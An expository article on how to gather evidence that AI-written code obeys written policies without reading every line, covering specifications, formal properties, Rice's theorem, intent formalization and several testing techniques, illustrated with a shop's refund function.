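# Checking that AI-written code follows the rules without reading every line

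## What it means for a program to conform to a policy

In software, a policy is a rule or set of rules that a program, or the way people make it, must obey. Policies come from statutes, contracts, company handbooks and the contribution guides of open-source projects. A program conforms to a policy when it obeys the policy in every case the policy covers, not just the cases someone has tried. The usual safeguard has long been to have a second programmer read the code before it goes into use. AI systems now produce code faster than people can read it, so the people responsible for the software need other reasons to believe it conforms.

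The code in question comes from coding agents, which are AI models that plan a task, edit files, run commands and submit the result with little or no human help. Like human programmers, they submit their work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. In code review, a colleague or project maintainer reads the changed lines, comments on them, may ask for corrections, and then either merges the change into the main code or declines it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of handing most reviewing to agents, notes that whoever submits a pull request may wait days for a reviewer to find the time.

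*More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 110 million pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, began with an agent's draft in September 2026. That was about six times the March figure, and the share of all pull requests that began this way rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same months. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) found smaller shares across a million open-source repositories, 2% in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, but it counted only pull requests that named an agent as co-author. The two counts cover different projects and months, but part of the gap probably comes from agent-written changes without that label.

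*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers of Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first one each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb used to think a pull request deserved a careful answer because it was evidence that someone had made the effort to learn the project. That inference fails when a short prompt is enough to produce one, because creating the change then takes far less effort than reviewing it.

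Surveys support this, though some of the numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites measurements by Faros AI, an analytics vendor, on 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time a change spent in review rose more than fivefold, and merges without any review rose by 31%. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey answers at one large software company, and found that using AI to review was not associated with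 less difficulty keeping up. This correlation does not show that the tools are useless, since the people with the longest queues may be the ones who turn to AI review, but it makes it hard to believe that the tools have solved the problem.

Writing code faster also doesn't shorten software development by much. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code take roughly 25–35% of the work. Even if agents reduced that share to zero, about two thirds of the work would remain, including review, and every extra pull request adds to it.

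### Review and verification

In March 2026 the programmer Peter Lavigne asked what it would take to use AI-generated code in production without reviewing it. An experiment led him to change his rule from always reviewing such code to always verifying it. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) reproduces the passage that defines reviewing as "reading the code line by line" and verifying as "confirming the code is correct, whether through review, machine-enforceable constraints, or both". Under these definitions, review is one optional way to verify code.

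Verification, in a broad sense, means gathering any kind of evidence that a program conforms to a policy. Computer scientists often reserve the word for mathematical proof, but the broad sense is more useful when evidence comes in degrees. A hundred passed tests and a proof are both evidence, though of very different strength. Neither sense covers everything a good reviewer looks for. Lamb complains of agent-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. Such code may well obey every applicable rule.

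Doubts about relying on reading code predate coding agents. Legal scholars had wanted to make automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or a visa and whose tax return the authorities audit, accountable by publishing the source code behind them. In response, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that such a process is fair.

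Reading the code is insufficient partly because experts miss things. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error. It passed an open-source project's vetting and remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and commercial tools designed to find that class of error also failed to detect it. Even a perfect reader could not fully predict a program's behaviour from its code, because that behaviour can depend on the time of day, on other software on the same machine, or on the version of a library it calls. Someone who has read the published rule also cannot tell whether the office applied it in a particular case. The problem is worse for lotteries, because an official can rerun a flawless program until it picks a favoured name.

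Disclosure is often unnecessary because other evidence can show that a program follows its rules. A programmer can supply a machine-checked proof that the code has a given property. Before it knows the cases, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule but prevents the agency from changing it afterwards. These tools let outsiders establish that every decision followed an announced set of rules, consistently applied. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and they treat whether the rules were good as a separate question.

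The obstacle for Kroll and colleagues was largely secrecy, whereas a company that uses coding agents has all of its code and lacks only the time to read it. Their argument against relying on reading still applies, but their argument for other evidence applies with a caveat. They also hold that the tools available during design are far more powerful than anything added later, and an agent that nobody told to write checkable code may not have done so. They also qualify their claim about reading with "often", and for forty lines of simple code, reading may be the easiest way to get evidence.

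### A refund function and five rules

For example, an online shop might use a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) to pay refunds. The function receives an order and a customer's request, calculates an amount, gets approval if the shop requires it, sends the money and writes a line to a log. The shop has five rules.

1. A refund never exceeds the amount paid (the ceiling rule).
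2. A refund above 200 euros needs a manager's approval, recorded before payment (the approval rule).
3. Card numbers never appear in the log (the card-number rule).
4. Customers who differ only in nationality get the same refund (the nationality rule).
5. Every change to the code comes with a test and discloses AI authorship (the process rule).

The ceiling rule relates input to output by requiring that refund(x) ≤ paid(x) for every order x. If the customer paid 80 euros, a refund of 80 passes and a refund of 95 fails, regardless of how the function computed the amount. The difficulty is in showing that the rule holds for every order.

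Checking the approval rule requires knowing the order of events as well as the amounts. If the function pays out 250 euros at 10:04 and the manager's approval arrives at 10:05, the day's records contain the right approval and the right payment, but the shop has still broken its rule. Checking the order requires a trace, which is the sequence of states that a program passes through in one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a rule of the same form, that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A trace breaks that rule if it contains a file read at some step i and a network write at a later step j. Similarly, a trace breaks the shop's rule if it contains a payment above 200 euros at step j and no approval of that refund at any earlier step.

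The card-number rule is a safety property, a rule that something must never happen. The forbidden event must be finitely observable, meaning that an observer can detect it after a finite time, and irremediable, meaning that nothing later can put it right. Deleting the log line an hour later does not help, because the rule was that the number never appears. Formally, if a trace breaks the rule, then some finite beginning of the trace already breaks it, and so does every possible continuation of that beginning. The ceiling and approval rules are also safety properties, so one finite run is enough to expose a breach of any of the three. A rule that every approved refund is eventually paid is a liveness property. No finite run can refute it, because the payment might still come later. Adding a fourteen-day deadline makes it a safety property, which is one reason to write deadlines into policies.

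A single run cannot show a breach of the nationality rule. Suppose the function pays a Polish customer 60 euros. This complies with the rule if a French customer with the same order and complaint also gets 60 euros, and breaches it if the French customer gets 80. The rule is that refund(x, n) = refund(x, m) for every order x and any two nationalities n and m, so it is a statement about pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider named rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties. Those that two finite runs can refute belong to a class called 2-safety, or more plainly, two-run rules.

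A standard way to turn such a rule into an ordinary safety property is to copy the program, rename every variable in the copy so that the two cannot interfere, and run the original and the copy together as one larger program. The nationality rule then requires that if the two sets of inputs agree in everything except nationality, the two refunds are equal at the end. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same construction, with k copies, works for any rule that k finite runs can refute. It does not work for every rule. If a shop promises that refunds take two days on average across all customers, no finite set of slow refunds refutes the promise, since enough quick ones can always bring the average down. The nationality rule is also hard to check from the shop's records, because two real customers hardly ever differ in nationality alone. The records will seldom contain a pair that reveals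 a breach, so somebody has to construct one by running the same order twice with only the nationality changed.

The process rule concerns how the function was produced. Two shops could run identical refund functions, one written by a person and one by an agent whose part nobody disclosed, and inspecting the code would not reveal which shop had broken the rule. A finished program also may not show which change added which test. Checking these things requires records such as pull requests, the project's version history, and the agent's trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of its actions during the task. These records can be missing. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, has built a tool in which developers write, review and integrate changes inside conversations with agents. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that when review happens this way, the pull request, if there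 is one, contains no record of it. Records can also be false. Kroll and colleagues observe that logs are ordinary files, which an intruder can rewrite to describe events that never happened. Careful organisations therefore restrict access to their logs or send them to a separate machine.

### What a check relies on

Before anyone can check the refund function, the shop needs a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check against. A formal specification is one written in a logical language. Kroll and colleagues describe a specification as a set of invariants, which are facts that hold for any input and in any program state, such as "the refund is at most the amount paid". Laws and company policies are seldom this exact, often on purpose, and people can still dispute whether a specification captures the policy even when a program meets it perfectly.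 A specification is also worth little without evidence that the program meets it. Regulators approved a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, based on its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug then led to six accidents and three deaths.

Testing the function also requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether a test's output is right. For the ceiling rule, the oracle compares two numbers. For the nationality rule, it needs the output of a second run. To check the refund for a customer who returns two items from a discounted set of three, someone has to work out the right amount independently, and may get it wrong.

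A check can pass a program that breaks the policy, which is a miss, or fail one that conforms, which is a false alarm. Suppose the shop enforces the card-number rule with a script that runs the function on sample orders and searches the log for sixteen digits in a row. The script will miss a function that logs card numbers with spaces between the groups of digits. It will raise a false alarm on a function that conforms but logs sixteen-digit order references. The shop can widen the search pattern to catch more formats, but this will usually cause more false alarms.

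Every guarantee also has a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct without checking. A proof that refunds never exceed payments typically assumes the correctness of the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the runtime that executes them, the proof checker, and the database that holds the amount paid. It also assumes that the program on the server is the one that was proved correct. Engineers can shrink or move the trusted base, but they can't eliminate it. For example, with a certifying compiler, which guarantees a property of whatever it produces, they verify the compiler once instead of verifying each program. A lecture at the University of Cambridge ranks code review as cheap and of variable reliability, tests as highly reliable for the paths they exercise, and mathematical proof as very expensive and of "absolute" reliability. Proof is that reliable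 only if the trusted base is sound and the specification is the right one.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can correctly check every program against every rule. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that, for any rule about what programs do that some programs obey and others break, no algorithm can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether a given program obeys it.

Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem* (2022) states the theorem's two conditions. The rule must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs obey it and others don't. It must also concern only behaviour, so that if two programs behave identically, either both obey it or both break it. A rule that a program must finish on every input concerns behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover a rule about whether a program's text contains an if-then-else statement, an example from Sofia University's *Rice's theorem*, and a simple search can check that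 rule.

The card-number rule shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a perfect checker for this rule existed. Take any program Q and any input, and write a new program that runs Q on that input, discards everything Q produces, and then writes a card number to the log. The new program breaks the rule if Q finishes and obeys it if Q runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The theorem also applies to any AI model that audits code, however capable, because the model is itself a program.

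The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. The shop has one refund function, and somebody may be able to prove a great deal about it. A checker can also return "don't know" for the programs it can't decide and be right about all the others. Programmers can write in a restricted style or language that makes a property easy to establish. Kroll and colleagues rest much of their case on this, since checks that fail in general can work well on programs designed for them. The shop might allow only one small module to send money, which a tool can enforce by checking the text of the code, and then concentrate on that module. It might also put a guard in front of the payment service that blocks any refund above the amount paid. The guard enforces the ceiling rule without anyone having to predict what the function will do, but it wouldn't help with the nationality rule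 because it checks only one refund at a time.

A checker may also err in one direction only. It can reject every program it fails to clear, which catches every breach but sometimes rejects sound code. Or it can reject a program only when it has found an actual breach, which avoids false alarms but lets some breaches through. A shop that handles card numbers may reasonably prefer the first kind, because nobody can recall a number once it has leaked. The shop will then need people to deal with the false alarms, and agents now submit changes so quickly that those people may end up with another queue of code to read.

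## Turning a written policy into something that can be checked

Every check of the refund function relies on a translation of the written policy into another form. A test compares an output with an expected value, a proof tool compares the program with a formula, and a scanner compares the program's text with a pattern. An AI auditor may start by extracting a list of rules from a document. Later checks depend on that translation being correct. If the shop's formula sets the approval threshold at 2,000 euros where the policy says 200, the function can pass its tests and a complete proof and still pay out 1,500 euros without a manager's approval. A proof against an empty specification always succeeds, because every program satisfies it.

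### From a sentence to a rule

Turning a written policy into something that can be checked usually takes four steps: splitting the text into single obligations, separating when each one applies from what it requires, deciding what the vague words mean, and writing the result in a form that a computer can check.

For the first step, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) gives the example of a hospital rule that nurses may read prescriptions but "they" may not change them. The paper's system replaces the pronoun and produces two rules, one that allows reading and one that forbids changes. The shop's approval rule also contains two obligations: a manager must approve the payment, and the approval must be recorded before the money leaves. If a manager approves by phone at 10:00 but logs the approval after the payment,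 the manager has met the first obligation but broken the second.

The rule applies to refunds above 200 euros, so it doesn't cover a refund of exactly 200 euros. A function that asked a manager about every refund would also conform, because the rule requires nothing for smaller refunds.

Several words then need settling. "A manager" might or might not include the manager who requested the refund. "Payment" could mean the moment the function sends the instruction or the moment the bank moves the money. The hardest word is "refund". Suppose a customer returns half of a 300-euro order on Monday and the other half on Thursday, and the function pays 150 euros each time without asking anyone. There are two plausible readings:

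- **Per payment:** for every payment p, if amount(p) > 200, a manager approved p and the record is earlier than p.
- **Per order:** for every payment p, if total(p) > 200, a manager approved p and the record is earlier than p. Here total(p) is p plus all earlier refunds on the same order.

The policy's wording allows both readings. If the limit applies to each payment separately, the function has followed the rule, but if it applies to the total, Thursday's payment breaks the rule by bringing that total to 300 euros. Checking each payment separately is easier to program because the function needs only the current amount, but it lets staff avoid approval by splitting a refund.

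Once the shop has chosen, it can write the rule in several forms. As a test, it might be a request for a 250-euro refund with no approval on file, where the expected result is that no money moves. The formulas above are close to what a proof tool needs. The process rule would become a script that inspects pull requests, and the researchers behind SWE-CC turned software projects' written rules into checkers of this sort. The shop could also use a policy language such as Rego, which belongs to Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that other programs can consult before they act:

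```
default allow := false
allow if input.amount <= 200
allow if { input.amount > 200; input.approval.role == "manager" }
```

If the function queries the engine just before paying, any approval in the input must already be on record. These three lines fit both readings, which differ only in whether the shop's software sets `amount` to the current payment or the running total. A reviewer who read only the rule could not tell which reading the shop had adopted.

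### Intent formalization

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Software has always had this gap, but Lahiri argues that AI models make it much worse, partly because their code looks right even when it is wrong. In one of Lahiri's examples, a user asks for code to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or only the numbers that never repeat (1, 3, 4). A typical model writes code for the first without asking. Lahiri proposes intent formalization, which automatically translates what a user wants into specifications that a tool can check.

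These specifications range from light to complete. The lightest are tests, which state the right answer for particular inputs. Code contracts are conditions that the program checks as it runs, so the shop could build the guard against excessive refunds into the function itself. This covers every real refund, but it detects an error only when one is about to happen. Logical contracts state such conditions in a language built for proof, such as Dafny, and a tool then tries to prove that they hold for all possible inputs. The most complete specifications are written in domain-specific languages, which are small languages made for one kind of task, and a tool can generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen used AI models to turn the prose standards for 20 network data formats into specifications of this kind, and a compiler then produced provably correct code for reading those formats.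 Lahiri would have most teams begin with a few tests at the points where a request is easiest to misread, and use more complete specifications only where they need more reliability.

All of this depends on the specification being right, and Lahiri claims there is no oracle for that "other than the user". Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion more formally in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. They treat a user's intent as the set U of all programs the user would accept. A specification defines another set, S, and a tool can check whether a program belongs to S. Because people leave details out of their descriptions, S usually contains some programs outside U. No tool can directly check whether a program is in U, because only the user knows what U contains.

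The person prompting the agent is often not the person entitled to interpret the policy. If a developer approves a test based on the per-payment reading, that confirms only how the developer understood the policy, and the shop's finance director may have meant the other reading. A court may settle the meaning of a statute years after the software went into use. But a policy leaves more evidence than a private wish does, because it has a text, usually some past decisions, and often an author who can answer questions.

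### Checking the specification itself

Researchers have only partial methods for showing that a specification is right. In *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues write that little is known about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one against a user's intent. The participants disagreed about what counts as a specification, and some thought that nearly any software artefact, including code, could be one.

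One way to check a specification, even before the program exists, is to try it on examples. Lahiri asks that a specification be sound, meaning it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. An unsound specification causes false alarms, and an incomplete one causes misses. To measure both properties, a tool starts with known pairs of inputs and correct outputs, all of which the specification should accept. The tool then changes the outputs to wrong ones, which the specification should reject. The share it rejects is its completeness score.

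The method has caught errors that experts missed. Reviewers had rated one AI-written specification "strong". It described a program that finds the elements two lists share, and it required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. But it didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Across the evaluation, the automated scores exposed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

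Testers have to choose the altered outputs for a policy carefully. Suppose a customer paid 80 euros and the right refund is 60. The ceiling rule rejects an altered refund of 95 but accepts one of 70. Accepting 70 lowers the rule's completeness score, even though the rule was never meant to determine the exact amount. A fair test would use only outputs that break the policy, which again requires someone who understands the policy to choose them.

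Examples can also help engineers write a specification. Chechik and colleagues describe a technique called sketching, in which an engineer writes the easy parts of a formula and leaves gaps for an algorithm to fill so that the formula fits a set of examples of good and bad behaviour. If no example covers a split refund, however, either reading of the policy will fit.

A tool can look for such cases by generating several candidate programs and finding inputs on which they behave differently. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, shows the user a test built from such an input, and the user marks the result right or wrong. TiCoder then discards the candidates that disagree with the answer. For the refund function, one candidate might pay Thursday's 150 euros at once and another might wait for a manager, and the shop would have to choose between them. In a study, 15 professional developers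 correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. That is a large improvement from a few yes-or-no questions, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, which are much simpler than most business software.

This method fails when all the candidates contain the same misreading. Councilman and colleagues work with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from a central machine called the controller. They asked six AI models for a program to copy a file from one path to another, and they intended both paths to be on the remote computer. All six models wrote code that copied the file from the controller, perhaps because Ansible's copy command does that by default. Because the models agreed, a tool that asked the user only about disagreements would have missed the mistake.

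Users can also misunderstand what a tool shows them. Chechik and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 181 participants understood logical formulas better when the formulas had fewer negations and operators. The same report describes a large study of students learning to write specifications, in which only hints that gave the exact location of an error improved the students' immediate performance.

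If a system is already running, a specification can also be checked against its records. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) notes that the database company MongoDB compared formal models with traces from its own software. It also cites results from the SysMoBench benchmark, in which AI-written specifications tended to fail by not matching the real system's behaviour rather than through syntax errors. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, applied this method to the payment software of a restaurant that Dubray owns. Each of the 101 trace excerpts records a state, an action and the next state. The specification starts in the first state, performs the action, and must reach exactly the recorded next state. Reference specifications written for the study matched all 101 excerpts. Versions with one rule deleted failed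 only the three excerpts that exercised the missing rule.

Traces record what a system does, which may differ from what it should do. If the shop's old software paid split refunds without approval, a specification that matched its records would permit them. Dubray's excerpts also came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment service. One query to the payment company's own test system showed that its replies were not in the format the code expected, so an entire recovery procedure could never run. Checks against the emulator could not have found this, because the emulator contained the same mistake as the code. Newly generated code may have no traces except those from an older system that did the same job.

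### Systems that automate the translation

AI models can now do much of the translation, but they can also produce something that only looks like a specification. One speaker at the seminar reported preliminary results from asking both people and AI agents to design search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but lost context and settled details too early, and the speaker called the documents "specifictions". Three recent systems are meant to prevent this, and differ in how much they leave for a person to check.

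Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system, which generates Rego rules from plain language, can run without a person. An AI model splits the text, then divides each rule into a decision (allow or deny), a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and a purpose. The system checks these parts against a list of terms the organisation uses, generates the code, and sends it back for correction if it fails to compile or breaks style rules. It also looks for certain omissions. For example, if the text mentions "their own records", the code must compare the record's owner with the person asking. Finally, the system generates tests with requests that the rule should allow and requests it should refuse.

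This system produced code that passed every check for 50.3% of 372 access rules from an existing dataset, against 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of the gap comes from how often each method produced any code. The single prompt did so for only 77 rules. The full system accepted 206 and rejected the other 166 as lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the dataset's annotations supplied all three. On the 77 rules that both attempted, the success rates were 90.9% for the full system and 74.0% for the single prompt.

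The code produced with the single prompt compiled cleanly even when it misstated the policy. It sometimes dropped a condition such as "for their team", or extended a permission for "the assigned nurse" to every nurse. For five of the eight rules that forbade something, it left out the prohibition and relied on refusing by default, which would not stop another rule from allowing the action. The full system got seven of the eight right, but eight rules are too few to give a reliable success rate.

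"Correct" here means that the code passed its tests, which the authors state is weaker than matching the policy's intent. The tests and the code come from the same extracted parts, so a misreading during extraction affects both. The system also adjusts each "should allow" request until it meets every condition in the generated rule. If the model had invented an extra condition, the adjusted request would meet that too, and the test would pass. The authors plan to separate test generation from code generation, which would address part of this problem.

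Astrogator, the system that Councilman and colleagues built for Ansible, relies on a person to confirm the specification, which is written in a formal language that resembles English. A user might read `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"` and see at once which computer each path refers to. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the name of a software package on each operating system, so the user doesn't need to know them. A verifier then works out how the generated program would change the computer, using symbols in place of unknown values, and compares those changes with the ones in the specification.

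The researchers had six AI models each write ten programs per task for 21 tasks, 1,260 in all, and ran them on virtual machines to see which worked. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). It rejected many of the other 57 correct programs because the knowledge base held only one of several valid answers. For example, it required a web address ending in ".git" when the shorter form worked too.

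Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from a single task, copying a file, where the models had used the wrong source computer. The verifier accepted them because the result would be right if the controller held an identical file. In total, 61 of the 70 depended on an assumption like this. Astrogator can list these assumptions so that the user can reject them, but in the evaluation no user reviewed them before the programs were accepted. Seven more of the 70 involved conditions. One task was to create a file if it did not already exist, and some programs overwrote the file when it did. The query had not ruled this out, which is a good reason to write down what should happen when a rule's condition is false.

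The researchers wrote all the queries themselves, so their numbers measure how well the verifier works when the specification is right, not whether an AI model can write such queries or whether ordinary users would notice a wrong one.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces what a person has to read. The system, also called interwhen, checks an AI agent's actions as it works, rather than source code, but it starts from the same kind of written policy. For each rule, an AI model writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It also writes a checker, a small program that returns true or false, and a proof that the checker returns true exactly when the specification holds. One rule from a simulated online shop is that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. Before the agent issues a refund, the checker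 compares the destination with the payment record and blocks the refund if it breaks the rule. A person has to compare only the short specification with the policy's sentence, because Lean has verified that the checker matches the specification. The researchers compared the specifications with the policy for all 20 rules of a telephone company and found no mismatches. Generating the checkers for that policy cost about two dollars.

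The researchers then tested the checkers on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for the telephone company. A mid-sized model working alone completed 32.2% of the tasks. Checkers based on the written policy alone raised this only to 42.1%. The largest gain, to 71.1%, came after the researchers studied the agent's traces on ten separate practice tasks and added rules that the policy had left out. For instance, the policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 gigabytes of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2. Checking that the agent had done everything the customer asked for, which is separate from obeying the policy, raised the figure to 87.7%. That result used Python checkers that people had validated. With automatically proved Lean checkers instead, it was 83.8%.

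Comparing the 20 rules with their specifications could not have revealed that gap, since a faithful translation of an incomplete policy is also incomplete. The checkers also tended to block too much on a set of safety tests with a vague policy, which included warnings such as not to call tools before obtaining the necessary information. The strictest checks raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 72.3% but lowered its helpfulness score on tasks it could have done safely from 98.2% to 89.3%.

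### When the specification is harder to write than the program

Even with this help, writing a specification may take more work than it saves. In the Imperial College London essay *The Specification Spectrum*, the computer scientist Benjamin Livshits calls this "specification inversion". To prove that a whole system is correct, someone must first write a complete and flawless account of what it should do. Livshits argues that for a messy real application, this is often much harder and takes much longer than writing the application. Programmers normally work out what they want while they write the code, but a full specification makes them do all of that thinking in advance, and they must now be exact in the specification instead of the program. Livshits adds that a core that has been proved correct still has to exchange data with databases, caches and other people's libraries, which nobody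 has specified.

The objection is a strong one against specifying everything, but checking a policy seldom requires that. The ceiling rule is a single inequality, however complicated the refund calculation is. Lahiri recommends partial specifications aimed at likely misunderstandings, and Councilman and colleagues also hold that a specification can be useful without being complete. Livshits reaches a similar position, favouring formal proof for selected parts alongside tests and strict data types.

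Dubray's restaurant system gives an idea of how much work this takes. The main payment module has 2,725 lines, and Dubray first checked four properties, each written as a short formula. One rules out any state in which the customer's payment has gone through but the register shows it as declined or cancelled, with no payment recorded and no note that would let the system recover it later. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures, and Dubray reproduced three of them in actual runs. Checking the formulas also required a model of the software and its surroundings, including lost messages and impatient customers. The model took 530 lines, far fewer than the module, but it also had to be correct.

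A partial specification also permits useless programs. A refund function that always paid nothing would obey the ceiling, approval, card-number and nationality rules. Customers would complain, so the shop would notice quickly, and it could treat the problem as an ordinary defect rather than a breach of those rules. The reply to Livshits is weaker for a policy that sets the result itself, such as a law entitling customers to a particular amount. A specification of that rule has to contain the whole calculation, including exceptions and rounding, and may be about as long as the code it checks.

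## Evidence from running the program

The most familiar way to check a program is to run it and look at the results. An example test specifies one input and the expected result. For the refund function, a test might create an order for 80 euros, request a full refund and check that the function pays exactly 80 euros. Programmers can write and read such tests quickly, and tests like these have exposed faults even in code that came with a mathematical proof.

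However, each example covers only one case. The talk *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines* (Keefer, 2026) describes a test of a user registry with room for three people. The test adds three users, then checks that the registry rejects a fourth. A registry that always stopped at three would pass this test, but it would wrongly reject users if its owner set the limit to fifty. Keefer, who works for the testing company Antithesis, calls the test "falsely general". Keefer also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

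### Stating the rules as properties

Property-based testing checks a general statement about a program on many automatically generated inputs, rather than checking a single example. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the statement: for every valid input x, the property P(x, f(x)) holds, where f(x) is the program's output. A generator draws the inputs, and an oracle checks the property on each one. There are usually too many valid inputs to try them all, so the test uses a sample. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing, draws 100 inputs by default.

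In Hypothesis, the ceiling rule and the nationality rule might look like this:

```
@given(orders(), requests())
def test_ceiling(order, request):
    assert refund(order, request) <= order.paid

@given(orders(), requests(), nationalities(), nationalities())
def test_nationality(order, request, n, m):
    restore_database()
    first = refund(order, with_nationality(request, n))
    restore_database()
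    second = refund(order, with_nationality(request, m))
    assert first == second
```

The test depends on somebody writing the generator `orders()` correctly. If it produces an order with a negative payment, which the shop could never receive, the test may raise a false alarm. If it never produces a discounted order, the test will miss a function that refunds the list price instead of the price paid. Like any specification, the property can also be too weak. In an example from Naziri and colleagues, a test checks only that a sorting function's output is in order, so it passes a function that loses elements.

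When a test fails, Hypothesis shrinks the input by looking for a smaller one that still fails. A fourteen-item order with three discounts might shrink to a single item with one cent off, which makes the fault much easier to find. Keefer suggests passing these small failing cases back to the coding agent.

Running the program can test the approval rule and the card-number rule, but not the process rule. Testing the approval rule requires a generator that produces sequences of requests and approvals, and an oracle that searches the resulting trace for a large payment with no earlier approval. A test of the card-number rule supplies the card number, so it can strip the spaces from the log and search for that exact number. Unlike the script that searched the log for sixteen digits, it would not confuse card numbers with order references, though it would still miss a number that the function had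 encoded in some other way.

Some behaviour is hard to observe from outside. Naziri and colleagues found this with cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule and reads its instructions from a text file. Its manual explains which lines are settings and which are jobs, but its output doesn't show how it classified a particular line. An AI-written test used cronie's limit of 1,000 settings to find out. The test put 1,000 settings in the file and then added the line in question, so cronie would report an error only if it treated that line as another setting. A shop can avoid the need for such indirect tests by requiring the refund function to record each approval and payment with a time.

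### Comparing two runs

For many inputs, such as a refund for two items from a discounted set of three, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Differential testing avoids this problem by running a second, trusted program on the same input and comparing the outputs. Keefer asked an AI model for a fast program to pack items into bins, and the model wrote one that only approximates the best packing, which Keefer did not want. A test that compares it with a slower reference version on random items would expose the difference. Keefer's test requires the two packings to be identical, so it would also reject an equally good packing that arranged the items differently. Comparing the number of bins would avoid that false alarm.

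The shop could run its new refund function alongside the old one on last year's requests and look into any cases where the results differ. Like a specification matched to old records, this test would miss any mistake that both versions share.

The nationality test also compares two runs, but of the same program on inputs that differ in one known way. Researchers call this metamorphic testing, and it is the natural way to test a two-run rule. To compare 27 nationalities, the shop can run the same order once for each nationality and check that all 27 refunds are equal, instead of running all 351 pairs separately. If the function involves any randomness, the shop should first run two identical requests to see how much the refund varies anyway.

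A paired test changes only the inputs the tester chooses. A function that ignored the nationality field but paid less to customers with Polish addresses would pass the test, because both runs would use the same address. Whether that function breaks the policy depends on how the shop reads "differ only in nationality". Under a stricter reading, the test would also need to change the address.

AI tools already write tests of these kinds. In a sample of 500 AI-written property tests, Naziri and colleagues found that 54% checked a condition on a single outcome, 21% compared two related runs, and 19% compared the program with another implementation. One such test, for software that serves language models to many users at once, checked that the answer to a request didn't depend on which other requests arrived with it.

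### Testing the tests

Test suites can pass bad code because they check too little. Line coverage, a common measure of thoroughness, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, but a test can run a line without checking what it did. Mutation testing measures more directly whether the tests catch faults. A tool plants a small fault in the program, such as a changed number or a deleted line, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they would also miss that fault if a programmer or an agent introduced it.

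Suppose the refund function requires approval when `amount > 200`, and the shop has two tests. One checks that a 100-euro refund goes through, and the other checks that a 250-euro refund without approval is blocked. If the tool deletes the approval check, the second test fails. If the tool changes 200 to 240, both tests pass, although the function would now pay out 230 euros without approval. A third test at 200.01 euros would catch this. The tests would also miss a change from `>` to `>=`, but that version only adds a manager's approval for refunds of exactly 200 euros, which the policy allows. The shop therefore has to review the faults its tests miss and decide which of them would break a rule.

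Mutation testing can only alter code that exists. If the shop interprets its approval rule as applying to the whole order, but the function never adds up split refunds, the tool has no addition step to remove. The technique also assesses only tests that somebody has already written, as *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) points out.

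### The arithmetic of a pass

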